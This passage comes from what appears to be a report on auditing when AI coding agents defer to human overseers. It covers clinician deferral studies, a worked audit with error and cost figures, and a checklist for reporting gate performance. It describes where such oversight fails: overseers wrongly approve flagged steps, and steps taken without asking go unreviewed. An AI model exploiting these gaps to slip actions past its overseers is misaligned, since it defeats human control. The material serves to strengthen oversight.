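Deferral removed the extra unneeded treatments that wrong predictions had caused, but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have read a missing AI prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, although they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test this difference. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness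 may also have contributed to the increase.

Bondi's participants judged one thing per picture, while the clinicians in the other experiment saw predictions for some diseases and none for the deferred ones. A coding agent that asks about one command in a plan of five resembles the clinicians' case, because the user may assume that the other four are safe. When an agent asks about some steps in a session, an auditor should therefore also review the steps it took without asking.

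Overseers' errors can matter more than the gate's. In the worked audit, the gate correctly flagged 400 steps. If overseers wrongly approved 42% of them, as the clinicians missed 42% of needed treatments, 168 errors would get through and the total time lost would rise from 4,700 to 9,740 minutes. The agent would have asked at 82% of the steps where a takeover was due, but people would have prevented the error at only 47%. At the clinicians' unaided rate of 31%, 124 errors would get through. To measure how often people prevent the error, an auditor can plant cases with known answers among the agent's real questions and compare the responses with those of people who see the same cases without a question from the agent.

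### What to report about a gate

A report on a deferral gate should contain:

- what counts as a takeover, and whether the labels come from live takeovers, blind review or actual damage, with the rate of agreement between reviewers
- the number of steps, sessions and users, the base rate, and how the auditor chose the steps
- coverage, precision and recall with their uncertainty, which in the worked audit are 90%, 40% (26% to 55%) and 82% (58% to 94%)
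- the total cost at stated values of c and L, next to the cost of always asking, never asking and following a simple rule
- calibration near the threshold, for each main group of users and tasks
- separate results for irreversible actions, including the number of cases and the highest miss rate they leave possible
- how often overseers answer correctly when the agent asks, with wrong approvals and wrong refusals counted separately
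- the versions of the agent and the predictor, and the date of the last audit
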